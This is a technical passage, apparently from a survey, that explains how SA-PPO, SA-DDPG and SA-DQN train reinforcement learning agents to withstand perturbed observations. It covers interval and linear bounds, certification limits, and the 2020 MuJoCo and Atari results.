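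If f were the mean action of a PPO agent with σ = 1, the true KL divergence would be 0 at every point of the ball, but IBP would still give a penalty of 0.125. The policy can't become any smoother, so training can reduce the penalty only by changing how the network computes its output, for example by shrinking these weights and storing the 1 in a bias. IBP therefore penalizes large weights that cancel as well as actual sensitivity to the input. In a deep network the errors compound, because each layer starts with intervals that are already too wide.

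### Lines in place of ReLUs

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the dependence on x by bounding each unit between two lines. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. The terms in *Fast and Complete* (2020) are "always active" if l ≥ 0, "always inactive" if u ≤ 0, and "unstable" if the input can take either sign. An always active ReLU just returns z and an always inactive one returns 0, so neither needs an approximation. For an unstable one, CROWN uses

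αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line has a slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is larger than |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lines.

The calculation then runs backward from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden units. For a lower bound, CROWN replaces each unit with a positive weight by its lower line and each unit with a negative weight by its upper line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the replacement until the function depends only on the observation x. The result has the form A·x + d, and its lowest value over the box is A·s + d − ε Σ|Aᵢ|. An upper bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

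In the example both units are always active, so the linear function is (x + 1) − x = 1. The x terms cancel before the box is used, and the bound is exact. If we add a third unit, ReLU(x − 0.1), its input ranges from −0.1 to 0.4, so it is unstable. CROWN uses x − 0.1 as its lower line because 0.4 is larger than |−0.1|. At x = 0 this line is −0.1, although a ReLU is never negative. In the last row of the table, a fourth unit subtracts the third, which makes the function flat again.

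| Function for x between 0 and 0.5 | True range | IBP | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) | exactly 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | exactly 1 |
| the same + ReLU(x−0.1) | 1 to 1.4 | 0.5 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 1.4 |
| the same + ReLU(x−0.1) − ReLU(x−0.1) | exactly 1 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

So linear bounds can also penalize a flat function, though much less. A tighter method keeps both possible lower lines, 0 and z, which form a triangle with the upper line. It then finds the extreme values by linear programming. This makes the second row exact and narrows the third to between 0.92 and 1.08. The third row still isn't exact because the method doesn't account for the last two units always having the same value. Linear programming is also slower.

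Policy networks often need an approximation for every unit whose input can vary, because their activation function is curved everywhere. The PPO settings that Andam and colleagues report, for example, use tanh.

Linear bounds aren't always tighter than IBP either. For the unit ReLU(x − 0.1) alone, IBP gives the correct lowest value of 0, while the linear bound gives −0.1. Training can widen this gap. Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained handwritten-digit classifiers with IBP at ε = 0.3, then tried to prove that no perturbation could cause an error. IBP failed to prove this for 10.7% of the test images and CROWN for 65.3%, because training with IBP had made the networks easier to verify with IBP. A loose certificate may therefore be due to the bounding method as much as to the policy.

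### CROWN-IBP and auto_LiRPA

CROWN needs l and u for every unstable unit. It can compute them by treating each hidden unit as an output and running the backward calculation from there. For a network of L layers with n units each, this takes about L·n times as long as an ordinary forward pass. The 2019 paper introduced CROWN-IBP, a shortcut that takes l and u from IBP and runs the backward calculation once, for the real outputs. The running time then grows with the number of outputs, which is small for a policy but can reach a thousand for an image classifier. In a network with a single hidden layer, the shortcut gives bounds as tight as full CROWN's, because IBP's intervals for the inputs to the hidden units are exact.

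Early implementations each covered one type of network, and someone had to derive the bounds by hand for every new type. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automated the derivation in a library called auto_LiRPA (LiRPA is short for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis). The library computes bounds for models written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. The bounds are differentiable, so a training program can adjust the weights to tighten them. SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN all get their relaxations from this library, in the mode that generalizes CROWN-IBP.

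The last step for SA-PPO is to turn the bounds on the mean action into a bound on the KL divergence. For each action coordinate, Andam and colleagues' version takes the end of the interval farther from the unperturbed mean, squares its distance from that mean, and divides by 2σ², then sums the results over all coordinates. This loosens the bound further, because there may be no single observation that pushes every joint's torque to its worst value at once.

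### Cost, and the gradual rise of ε

IBP adds two passes through the network. Each step of PGD or SGLD needs a forward and a backward pass, so ten steps can take more computation than a relaxation if the network is small. Xu and colleagues timed training on image classifiers and found that IBP took 1.9 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary training. Linear bounds took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long with loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of bounding every output first. Without loss fusion, they took 4.7 to 9 times as long, and training ran out of memory for most of the networks.

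Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that training an Atari agent on one graphics card took about 15 hours with ordinary DQN, 40 with SA-DQN using a gradient search, and 50 with SA-DQN using a relaxation. They expected the extra time to matter less for simulated robots, because the simulator took up most of the training time in many of those tasks. But in newer measurements by Andam and colleagues on the running robot HalfCheetah, PPO with the SA-PPO penalty and a relaxation took 1.9 times as long as plain PPO. Collecting data took only 17% of that time, while computing the relaxation took 27%.

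Both methods raise ε slowly from 0, because at the full radius the upper bounds are so loose early in training that the penalty can overwhelm the rest of the loss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* reports that without such a schedule, no network learned anything on handwritten digits at ε = 0.4. The best reached 11.35% accuracy, the same as answering "1" for every image. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports a test in which raising ε 2.5 times faster than usual stopped IBP training from converging.

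The reinforcement learning versions spend much of their training on this rise:

| Algorithm | Training before the penalty | ε rises from 0 | ε stays at its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | none | first three quarters | last quarter |
| SA-DDPG | 1 million steps | 0.5 million steps | 0.5 million steps |
| SA-DQN | 1.5 million steps | 4 million steps | 0.5 million steps |

SA-PPO and SA-DDPG follow the same schedule with SGLD as with a relaxation. With a relaxation, they also change the type of bound during training, following CROWN-IBP, which starts with linear bounds to keep early training stable and usually shifts to IBP as ε grows. However, the 2019 CROWN-IBP paper found that at large ε, an older form of training with linear bounds stopped the network's weights from growing while its verified error rose. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that such training restricts the network too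 much. At the smallest ε on color images, they kept the linear bounds throughout.

### What a bound certifies

A gradient search can prove that a policy is fragile by finding an observation that changes its action, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the policy is safe. One SA-DQN agent trained with PGD kept its perfect score of 21 in Pong under attack, yet the relaxation couldn't certify any of its actions. From these two results, we can't tell whether the agent is robust at every step or has weaknesses that the attack missed.

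Training against an upper bound is useful because a small bound forces the true maximum to be small. But minimizing the bound does not guarantee that the original objective is minimized, although Zhang and colleagues write that it does. For the flat function above, the true maximum is already 0, so lowering IBP's bound from 0.5 gains nothing and may reduce return if the network needs those weights elsewhere.

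For a DQN agent, a certificate at a state proves that no observation in the ball changes the action. The relaxation bounds Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) from above for every alternative a to the preferred action a\*, and if none of these bounds is positive, the agent keeps a\*. If this holds at every step of an episode, the attacked agent takes the same actions as the unattacked one, so the return is certified for that starting position and those random events in the game. Uncertified steps make the worst return hard to compute, because the episode branches wherever more than one action is possible. Two possible actions at each of 20 such steps give more than a million branches.

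With continuous actions, almost any perturbation shifts the torque a little, so we can't rely on any step staying unchanged. A relaxation can bound that shift at the states of a recorded episode, but even a small shift leads the robot to a slightly different next state, which those bounds don't cover. Covering every state in advance by dividing the state space into boxes would take 100 billion boxes for Hopper, even with only ten intervals for each of its 11 coordinates.

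The certified values are also far too large for the theory to give a useful guarantee. SA-PPO's certified bound on the KL divergence for Hopper averages 0.12 over the states its agent visited. At the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the corrected bound on lost return is informative only when the KL divergence is below 0.0002, about 600 times smaller.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a probabilistic way to tighten linear bounds for neural networks in general. It would still have to be tried on policies, and a bound that holds only with some probability gives a weaker certificate. Policy smoothing adds random noise to the agent's observations instead of relaxing the policy network. The noise makes it possible to derive a lower bound on the expected return, which a relaxation of the network can't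 provide. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) presents a training method that extends this guarantee to larger perturbations, though only for discrete actions. The smoothing certificates in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* cover ℓp balls with finite p, such as the Euclidean ball, so they don't directly cover the box that SA-PPO uses.

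## SA-PPO and SA-DDPG: penalties on changes in continuous actions

When actions are continuous, training can limit how much an attacker changes them but can't prevent every change. SA-PPO and SA-DDPG define the change differently, but their penalty formulas are almost the same.

### The SA-PPO penalty

The policy network of a PPO agent outputs a mean action μ(s). The covariance matrix C of the Gaussian distribution around it is diagonal, with one variance σⱼ² for each joint j. Training adjusts these variances, but they don't depend on the state. For two Gaussians over n joints, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances C₁ and C₂, the KL divergence is

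½ [ log(det C₂ / det C₁) + tr(C₂⁻¹C₁) − n + (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ C₂⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁) ].

The covariance is the same at s and at ŝ. The logarithm is therefore 0, and C⁻¹C is the identity matrix, whose trace n cancels the −n. Only the last term remains, which is the squared difference of the means, scaled by the variances. SA-PPO takes its maximum over the ball and sums over the recorded states:

R = Σₛ max { ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ(ŝ) − μⱼ(s))² / σⱼ² : ŝ ∈ B(s) }.

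The KL divergence is summed over the joints. If an attacker can shift every joint's mean by a tenth of its σ, the divergence is 0.015 for Hopper, which has three motors, and 0.085 for Humanoid, which has 17. The corresponding total variation distances are about 0.07 and 0.16.

Dividing by σ² makes the penalty larger when the agent explores less. A shift of 0.05 in one joint's mean action adds 0.00125 to the penalty when σ is 1, and 0.125 when σ is 0.1. PPO agents usually start with a wide distribution and narrow it as they learn, so the same κ has more effect late in training. If the penalty's gradient reaches the variances, training can also lower the penalty by making the actions noisier, while the mean action moves as far as before. This doesn't help an agent that executes its mean action at test time.

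A reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper pointed out that virtual adversarial training, a method for smoothing classifiers in supervised learning, already used exactly the same penalty. The reviewer would also have liked to see several smoothing techniques compared. The paper adds a link between the penalty and lost return, and versions of the penalty for three reinforcement learning algorithms.

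Another reviewer asked why the agents did worse under an attack designed to induce low-value actions than under one that maximizes the KL divergence that SA-PPO minimizes. One explanation is that the penalty depends only on the size of the change in the action. SA-PPO therefore penalizes a large but harmless change in one joint more than a slight weakening of a leg's push that could topple the robot.

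### The SA-DDPG penalty

SA-DDPG's penalty comes from the smoothed agent of Theorem 6, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each action π(s), on paper. Its total variation distance is roughly proportional to d/σ for small d, where d is the Euclidean distance between π(s) and π(ŝ). Since σ is a constant, it can be absorbed into the weight κ, which leaves

R = Σₛ max { ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂ : ŝ ∈ B(s) }.

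This noise is separate from the noise that DDPG uses for exploration, which affects the agent's experience but doesn't appear in the penalty.

The paper is inconsistent about whether to square the distance. The pseudocode in its appendix uses the distance, while the text describes its square. Both have their maximum at the same ŝ, but their gradients with respect to the action differ. The gradient of the distance has the same size however small the shift is, while the gradient of the square shrinks with the shift. Training with the square therefore does little to remove the last bit of sensitivity.

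With the distance squared, SA-DDPG's penalty differs from SA-PPO's only by a constant factor when all joints have the same σ. SA-PPO multiplies the squared distance by κ/(2σ²), which is 50κ at σ = 0.1.

### One training step of each algorithm

SA-PPO works in rounds. In the 2020 experiments, one round went as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy for 2,048 time steps on true observations and records the states, actions and rewards.
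2. The program fits the value network to the recorded returns and estimates the advantage of each action.
3. It sets the radius of the ball, which on Hopper grows over the first 732 of the 976 rounds.
4. For each recorded state, it searches the ball for the observation ŝ that shifts the mean action most, or it computes an upper bound on that shift with a convex relaxation.
5. It adds κ times the penalty to the PPO loss and updates the policy network in minibatches of 64 states, going through the data ten times.

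When ŝ comes from a search, the update lowers the KL divergence between the policies at s and ŝ. It can do this by moving either action toward the other. The PPO loss makes it more likely to move the action at ŝ, because that loss already pulls the action at s toward whatever earned the most reward there.

SA-DDPG draws a random minibatch from a memory of up to a million stored steps and trains the critic on it exactly as ordinary DDPG does. It then finds or bounds the largest action change around each sampled state. The actor's update combines a step that raises the critic's estimate of Q with one that shrinks this action change. The slowly updated copies of both networks then move a thousandth of the way toward the current weights.

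The penalty never affects the critic directly, so the critic's estimates may not be smooth in the observation. They don't need to be, because the agent doesn't use the critic to choose actions after training.

### Choosing κ

For SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues chose κ from 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For SA-DDPG, they chose from 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 on the low-dimensional InvertedPendulum and Reacher tasks, and from 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 on the others. The two sets aren't comparable. DDPG's actor maximizes Q-values, which can reach the hundreds because the experiments didn't rescale rewards, so a penalty on small action changes probably needs a large multiplier to have any effect.

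A one-joint example gives a feel for these weights. Suppose that the best action is 2s, that the ordinary loss is the average of (a − 2s)², and that s has a mean square of 1. The policy is a = ks, so an attacker with radius ε can shift the action by kε. If training adds κ times the square of this shift, the best slope is

k = 2/(1 + κε²).

With ε = 0.05, the slope falls from 2 to 1.86 at κ = 30, to 1.6 at κ = 100, and to 0.57 at κ = 1,000. The agent with κ = 1,000 responds only weakly to its observations.

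In this example, the penalty does more harm than the attacker: without it, the attacker can raise the loss only to 0.01, while κ = 100 raises the loss to 0.16 with no attacker present. This happens because a policy with a slope of 2 everywhere is already as smooth as the task allows. A neural network can be far steeper than its task requires in some places, and a penalty that removes only this extra steepness raises the loss only slightly.

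### The experiments of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, and SA-DDPG on Ant, Hopper, InvertedPendulum, Reacher and Walker2d. SA-PPO used the same settings as plain PPO except for κ and the schedule for ε. Its policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, while the DDPG networks had layers of 400 and 300 units.

The reported result is each agent's lowest average return under five attacks. The first adds random noise to the observations, the second uses a critic's value estimates to choose the perturbation, and the third maximizes the change in the agent's action. The fourth, robust Sarsa, trains its own estimate of the agent's Q-values and uses it to find observations that lead to low-value actions. The fifth combines the third and fourth.

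| Task | Agent | Clean return | Return under the worst attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 884 | 17% |
| Humanoid | SA-PPO (SGLD) | 6,624 | 6,074 | 92% |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 733 | 23% |
| Hopper | SA-PPO (SGLD) | 3,523 | 1,403 | 40% |
| Ant | DDPG | 1,487 | 142 | 10% |
| Ant | SA-DDPG (SGLD) | 2,186 | 2,007 | 92% |

SA-PPO's strongest results are on Humanoid and Ant. On Hopper, it nearly doubled the return under attack, but the attacker still took away 60% of the clean return. A small remaining shift in the policy's actions may do much more damage on Hopper because a one-legged robot has few ways to recover from a bad landing.

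"Worst" means the lowest return under these five attacks, so the true worst return can be lower. In a follow-up project, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original, train an attacker with reinforcement learning. They report in *ATLA robust RL* that such attacks can be significantly stronger than the earlier ones.

Two deep reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different agents. One reviewer complained that the submitted paper gave no standard deviation across training runs, so readers couldn't tell whether some of the smaller improvements were meaningful. The published version reports at least 15 repeats of each PPO experiment and, for DDPG, the median of 11 runs. The "±" figures in its tables of attack results give the spread over 50 episodes. A small value there means that an agent performs consistently across episodes, but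 it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

### Naive adversarial training

The obvious rival to a penalty is to attack the agent while it gathers experience. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents this way, with an attacker perturbing either half of the training steps or all of them. On Hopper, the agent attacked on half its steps reached a clean return of only 174, against 3,168 for plain PPO. It had hardly learned to hop. The returns under the robust Sarsa attack were no better on the other tasks:

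| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| Attack on half the steps | 49 | −12 | 98 |
| Attack on every step | 4 | −114 | 113 |
| SA-PPO, SGLD | 1,403 | 2,606 | 6,201 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 1,236 | 2,168 | 4,707 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the method's origin in supervised learning, where training data come with correct answers. That might matter because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still has the label "cat", so a classifier that gets it wrong learns the right answer. A robot under attack learns only how much reward its wrong action earned, and if it then falls over, the episode ends before it has learned much about walking. With SA-PPO, the robot walks undisturbed while it gathers data, and its own action at s serves as the label for every observation near s.

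These returns show that the naive method fails, but they make a weak baseline, because an agent that can't hop even without an attacker can't show whether training under attack makes hopping more robust. One reviewer suggested dropping the adversarially trained agents from the tables to save space, since they did badly throughout. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, returns to the idea and trains both the agent and an attacker with PPO. One version of its method adds a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's, so the two defenses can also work together.

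### Search or relaxation

In the table above, the agents trained with SGLD did better on all three tasks, by about 1,500 points on Humanoid. For DDPG, the better method depended on the task. On Ant, the SGLD agent kept 2,007 points under its worst attack, while the agent trained with a convex relaxation fell to 1,820 under robust Sarsa alone. On InvertedPendulum, which awards one point for each step the pole stays up, the worst attack left the SGLD agent with 423 points and the relaxation agent with the full 1,000. Plain DDPG dropped the pole after about 92 steps.

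The known weaknesses of the two methods could explain part of this. On InvertedPendulum the attacker has a large radius of 0.3, and a single direction that SGLD misses can tip the pole. InvertedPendulum also has only four inputs and one action, so the relaxation's bound has less room to become loose. Humanoid has 376 inputs and 17 actions, so the bound may far exceed any change an attacker could cause, and part of the penalty would then fall on harmless features of the network.

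The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the solver, though. The noise error that Andam and colleagues report would have weakened the SGLD search and made the penalty smaller, which may have suited the larger robots. The same κ also has more effect when it multiplies a loose upper bound than a real change.

The ranking can also depend on the attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Sarsa attack on Humanoid without the part of its training that makes its value estimates robust. The relaxation agent then scored slightly higher, with 6,241 points against 6,115. If they had used only this weaker attack, the two solvers would have looked about equally good on that task.

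Under the robust Sarsa attack, SA-DDPG with a relaxation also did better than plain DDPG on the remaining tasks, though the gains were less impressive than on InvertedPendulum. The average return rose from 606 to 1,258 on Hopper, from 959 to 1,986 on Walker2d, and from −21.7 to −11.4 on Reacher, where rewards are negative. On Walker2d, the standard deviation over episodes was 1,993, about as large as the average, which therefore covers both very good and very bad episodes.

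### Why clean return sometimes rose

SA-PPO's clean return was 26% higher than plain PPO's on Humanoid and 11% higher on Hopper, and SA-DDPG's was 47% higher than plain DDPG's on Ant. The penalty restricts the policy, so it shouldn't raise the best clean return that the policy can reach. Plain training must therefore stop well short of the best policy, and the penalty must help it get closer.

On Humanoid, the penalty made training much less sensitive to a poor choice of learning rate. With the published PPO settings, which came from a grid search, plain PPO reached only about 2,000 points after 10 million steps. Zhang and colleagues then searched for new learning rates and raised this to about 5,000, the baseline in their table. SA-PPO reached returns similar to its published ones even with the old learning rates. One reviewer suggested that the penalty acts as a smoothness prior, a built-in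 preference for smooth policies. Such a preference suits a walking robot, because its best torques rarely need to change abruptly between nearly identical postures.

On Ant, the gain must have come in the second half of training, because SA-DDPG runs without its penalty for the first million of its 2 million steps. Some of the improvement could also come from selecting κ, since SA-PPO had six candidate values on each task and SA-DDPG had four, while the plain algorithms had no equivalent parameter to choose.

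DDPG is an old and unstable baseline, so a gain over it may not carry over to its successors. A reviewer asked about TD3 and SAC, two later algorithms for continuous actions, and suggested that their stabilizing tricks might already handle noisy states, making the penalty unnecessary. The paper's code page, *SA DDPG*, recommends both algorithms for better performance and describes the penalty as directly applicable to them. TD3 has a deterministic actor, so SA-DDPG's formula applies unchanged. SAC's network, however, usually computes the variances from the observation as well, so they differ between s and ŝ, and the logarithm and the trace in the KL divergence no longer cancel.

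### SA-PPO in later work

The returns on the authors' code page, *SA DDPG*, differ somewhat from those in the paper. For Hopper under attack, the page lists 661 points for plain PPO and 1,563 for SA-PPO, while the paper reports 733 and 1,403. For Ant, the page lists 189 for DDPG and 2,025 for SA-DDPG, while the paper reports 142 and 2,007. The penalized methods score higher in both sources, but SA-PPO improves on PPO on Hopper by a factor of 2.4 on the page and 1.9 in the paper. A later method's 10% gain over SA-PPO on Hopper is smaller than the difference between the two SA-PPO figures.

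Later papers kept SA-PPO as a baseline but tested it under different conditions. In 2021, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* called it the state of the art for continuous control and tested its relaxation version against a learned attacker on four MuJoCo tasks. This test is harder than the five attacks used in 2020, so a lower return doesn't mean the original result failed to replicate.

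The penalty was still in use in 2026, when *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust reinforcement learning algorithms, combined it with a learned attacker. *RobustRLlib* sets the penalty's weight to 0.3 on Hopper and Walker2d and 0.03 on HalfCheetah, within the range that Zhang and colleagues searched. But its inner maximization takes two steps instead of the original ten, and the policy's learning rate on Hopper is 0.001, up from 0.0004. Because the attacker, the number of steps and the learning rate all differ, the return of an agent trained with these settings can't confirm or refute the 2020 figure of 1,403 points.

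Even the radius needs checking before comparing results on Hopper. *RobustRLlib* uses ε = 0.075, as Zhang and colleagues did for SA-DDPG, but the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper lists the PPO agents' returns under the robust Sarsa attack at ε = 0.05. If 0.05 is not a misprint, later attacks at 0.075 have used a box 50% wider in every coordinate.

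## SA-DQN: keeping the highest-valued action unchanged

A DQN agent chooses among discrete actions, such as button presses in a video game, which can't shift slightly the way a torque can when an observation is slightly wrong. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so an attacker has an effect at a given step only by changing which action that is. SA-DQN therefore penalizes the risk that another action gets a higher Q-value than the preferred one.

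### A distance of 0 or 1

Because a greedy policy puts all its probability on one action, the total variation distance between its action distributions at s and ŝ is always 0 or 1. The bound in Theorem 5 therefore guarantees no loss if the action never changes, but is too loose to be useful if even one observation changes it.

The distance doesn't work as a training loss either. It is always 0 or 1, and small changes to the network's weights almost never change it, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The loss should instead measure how close the agent is to switching actions. The obvious choice is the margin, which is the highest Q-value among the other actions minus the Q-value of the preferred action. The margin is negative while the agent keeps its choice and reaches zero where it switches.

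### The hinge penalty

Let a\* be the action with the highest Q-value at the true state s. The penalty that Zhang and colleagues use for SA-DQN is

R = Σₛ max { m(s), −c }, with m(s) = max { Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*) : ŝ ∈ B(s), a ≠ a\* },

where c is a small positive constant. The margin m(s) is the most by which any other action can exceed a\* anywhere in the ball. Once a\* leads by at least c throughout the ball, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the weights. Training adds κ times the penalty to the ordinary DQN loss, with κ chosen from 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02.

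The paper introduces this hinge loss as a practical way to keep the top action in place, but it also has an exact link to the total variation distance. For every state,

largest total variation distance in the ball ≤ 1 + max{ m(s), −c }/c.

The right side is 0 when a\* leads by c or more, and above 1 when another action can overtake it. Its sum over a batch is an upper bound on the number of states where an attacker can change the action.

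Take a frame of Pong in which the agent can move its paddle up, leave it or move it down, and let c = 0.1:

| Action | Q-value at s | Range over the ball | Bound on its lead over "up", from the ranges | The same bound, computed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | | |
| Stay | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| Down | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

The ranges alone can't rule out a switch, because the top of the range for "stay" (0.95) is above the bottom of the range for "up" (0.9). But those two values may never occur at the same observation. SA-DQN with a convex relaxation bounds the differences between action values directly, and here it shows that "stay" is always at least 0.12 below "up", which certifies the action. This lead is also larger than c, so the penalty is −0.1 and its gradient is zero.

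A gradient search gives a lower bound on the largest lead that "stay" can have over "up", while the relaxation gives an upper bound. The search might find an observation at which "stay" is 0.15 below "up", and the penalty would again be −0.1. Suppose the relaxation could prove only that the lead of "stay" is at most 0.3. Training with the search would leave this bound as it is, because the penalty is already at its minimum, while training with the relaxation would keep tightening it. An agent trained with PGD can therefore resist attacks even if none of its actions can be certified.

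The penalty doesn't require the Q-values to be smooth. The Atari networks compute Q-values by combining one branch for the value of the state with another for the advantages of the actions. The state's value is the same for every action, so it cancels from the margin. A false observation can therefore raise or lower all the Q-values by the same amount, however large, without adding to the penalty.

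### A label that the agent chooses itself

Robust image classification also aims to keep the top output unchanged. By treating a\* as the correct label of the observation, SA-DQN can use the attacks, bounds and losses developed for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, would also work in place of the hinge loss.

Unlike a classifier, whose labels stay fixed during training, SA-DQN recomputes a\* from the current network at every step. If "up" leads "stay" by 0.01, the penalty widens the gap. If the next update from the reward data puts "stay" ahead, the penalty favors "stay" instead. Early in training, when the ranking is close to arbitrary, this could entrench a bad choice. SA-DQN therefore trains for a long time before applying the penalty, so the Q-values have time to reflect actual rewards.

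A robust classifier must be correct as well as consistent, but the penalty only trains the agent to be consistent. An agent that always moves its Pong paddle up could have a certification rate of 100% and still lose, so the rate means little without the clean return.

States in which two actions are almost equally good cause a further problem. Because the ball around s includes s itself, m(s) can never be lower than minus the gap between the two best Q-values at s. If that gap is 0.02 and c is 0.1, the penalty remains active even for a network whose output is constant over the whole ball. Training can then reduce the penalty only by widening the gap beyond what the rewards justify. DQN uses each state's Q-values in the targets for earlier states, so the distortion can spread. The hinge also gives the same penalty to a harmless switch and a disastrous one when their margins are equal. RADIAL's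 overlap loss later changed this.

Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated learning from rewards and training for robustness. They trained an ordinary Q-network on the rewards and a second "student" network to imitate its preferred action under perturbation. The robustness loss therefore can't distort the Q-values directly, but the method needs two networks, and the quality of the actions the student copies limits its performance.

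*Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* also trains a student on the choices of a teacher that isn't robust. The 2020 paper reports that the students roughly matched their teachers' clean returns on Freeway, Bank Heist and Pong and stayed stable under attack, but fell short of the teachers' clean returns on Boxing and Road Runner.

### The Atari results of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-DQN on four Atari games with ε = 1/255, which lets each pixel change by at most one brightness step. They used a ten-step PGD attack, which searches for any observation that makes the agent leave its preferred action, regardless of how much worse the new action is.

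This was enough to ruin plain DQN. Its return in Pong fell from 21, the best possible score, to −21, the worst. In Freeway it fell from 34 to 0, and in BankHeist from 1,308 to 56. Attacking the agent on half the frames during training, the method of an earlier study by Behzadan and Munir, didn't help. The table gives each agent's clean return, followed by its return under attack:

| Game | Training under attack | SA-DQN, PGD | SA-DQN, relaxation | Certification rate, relaxation |
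|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 → −21 | 21 → 21 | 21 → 21 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 25.4 → 0 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 30 → 30 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | 1,126 → 9 | 1,245 → 1,006 | 1,235 → 1,232 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 → 14 | 34,032 → 20,402 | 44,638 → 44,732 | 0.475 |

Attacks did not measurably lower the returns of agents trained with a relaxation in any game, though on Freeway these agents scored four points below plain DQN without an attack. Their small gain under attack on RoadRunner is noise, since returns there varied by about 8,000 between episodes. Attacks with 50 steps were no more effective than those with ten.

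The agents trained with PGD lost 30% of their return on Freeway, 19% on BankHeist and 40% on RoadRunner against the same kind of attack they had trained on. Their certification rate was 0 in all four games. The relaxation was therefore clearly the better solver for discrete actions, although SGLD often did better for continuous ones. One likely reason is that the hinge stops at −c, so a loose bound on the margin no longer affects training once it falls below that value. A loose bound on a KL divergence, by contrast, keeps penalizing the network even when the policy is already smooth.

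RoadRunner is the hardest result to interpret. The relaxation certified fewer than half of the agent's actions, but the attack didn't reduce its return. The bound may have been too loose to certify actions that were in fact safe. PGD may also have changed some actions, but only where the alternative was about as good. An attack that looked for the action changes that reduce return the most would better test the second explanation.

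The agents trained for 6 million frames, while most DQN papers used 20 million, so the agents' clean returns may be lower than published baselines. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN also updated its target network every 32,000 steps instead of every 2,000, which improved convergence. The penalty is therefore not the only difference from plain DQN in that game.

The returns that Zhang and colleagues quote for Fischer and colleagues' imitation-learning method come from students that also faced an attacker during training. On Freeway, that student's return was 32.53, higher than SA-DQN's 30. A student trained without an attacker got 27.93 on Freeway under a four-step attack, and SA-DQN beats such students in all four games. Part of that lead comes from a stronger starting point, since the plain DQN agent scored 1,308 on BankHeist without an attacker in the 2020 experiments but only 222 in the 2019 ones.

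Fischer and colleagues also trained students with interval bounds. In every game, the largest radius within which they could certify the student's action averaged more than one brightness step. But the Pong student's clean return was only 5.13, compared with 20.20 for their plain DQN. SA-DQN did much better, with a perfect score and every action certified.

### From certified actions to certified return

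In Pong, the relaxation certified the action at every frame of the test episodes, which guarantees a score of 21 in those episodes against any attack within the ball.

The guarantee doesn't cover all games of Pong because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, nobody can check every possible random start. Certified image classifiers have the same limitation, since their guarantees cover only the images in a test set.

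Freeway's certification rate is also 1.000, so by the same argument its return of 30 should hold under attack. But the rate is rounded to three decimals, so it would still appear as 1.000 if one frame in several thousand were uncertified. The paper makes the claim explicitly only for Pong.

A certification rate below 100% also guarantees less in a game than in image classification. If a method certifies 98 of 100 images as correctly classified, the error rate on those 100 images under attack is at most 2%, because the result for one image doesn't affect the others. In a game, one changed action can lead to frames that never appeared in the recorded episode, and the certificates from that episode don't cover them. A certification rate of 0.984 in BankHeist therefore doesn't guarantee 98.4% of the return.

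Finding the worst return by playing out every branch takes mⁿ episodes, where n is the number of uncertified steps and m is the number of possible actions at each one (the paper prints nᵐ, which is far too small). With two possible actions at each uncertified step, checking a thousand steps at BankHeist's rate of uncertified steps would take about 65,000 episodes, even if the new branches contained no more uncertified steps than the original. At RoadRunner's rate, the number of episodes would have 159 digits. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a certified return is out of reach for most tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex.

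The averaged form of Theorem 5 avoids the branching, but BankHeist's uncertified share of 1.6% is slightly above the 1% limit that applies at γ = 0.99. The theorem gives earlier steps more weight. If the share is still 1.6% under that weighting, the bound allows a loss of 320, although the largest possible loss is 200 with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, as they are in training. The attacks in the experiment lowered the agent's score by about 3 points out of 1,235.

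Even the full guarantee on Pong holds only for perturbations that change each pixel by at most 1/255. Shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel changes the brightness at the edges of the ball and the paddles by far more than that, so no certificate covers it.

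## RADIAL and WocaR: penalties weighted by what a wrong action costs

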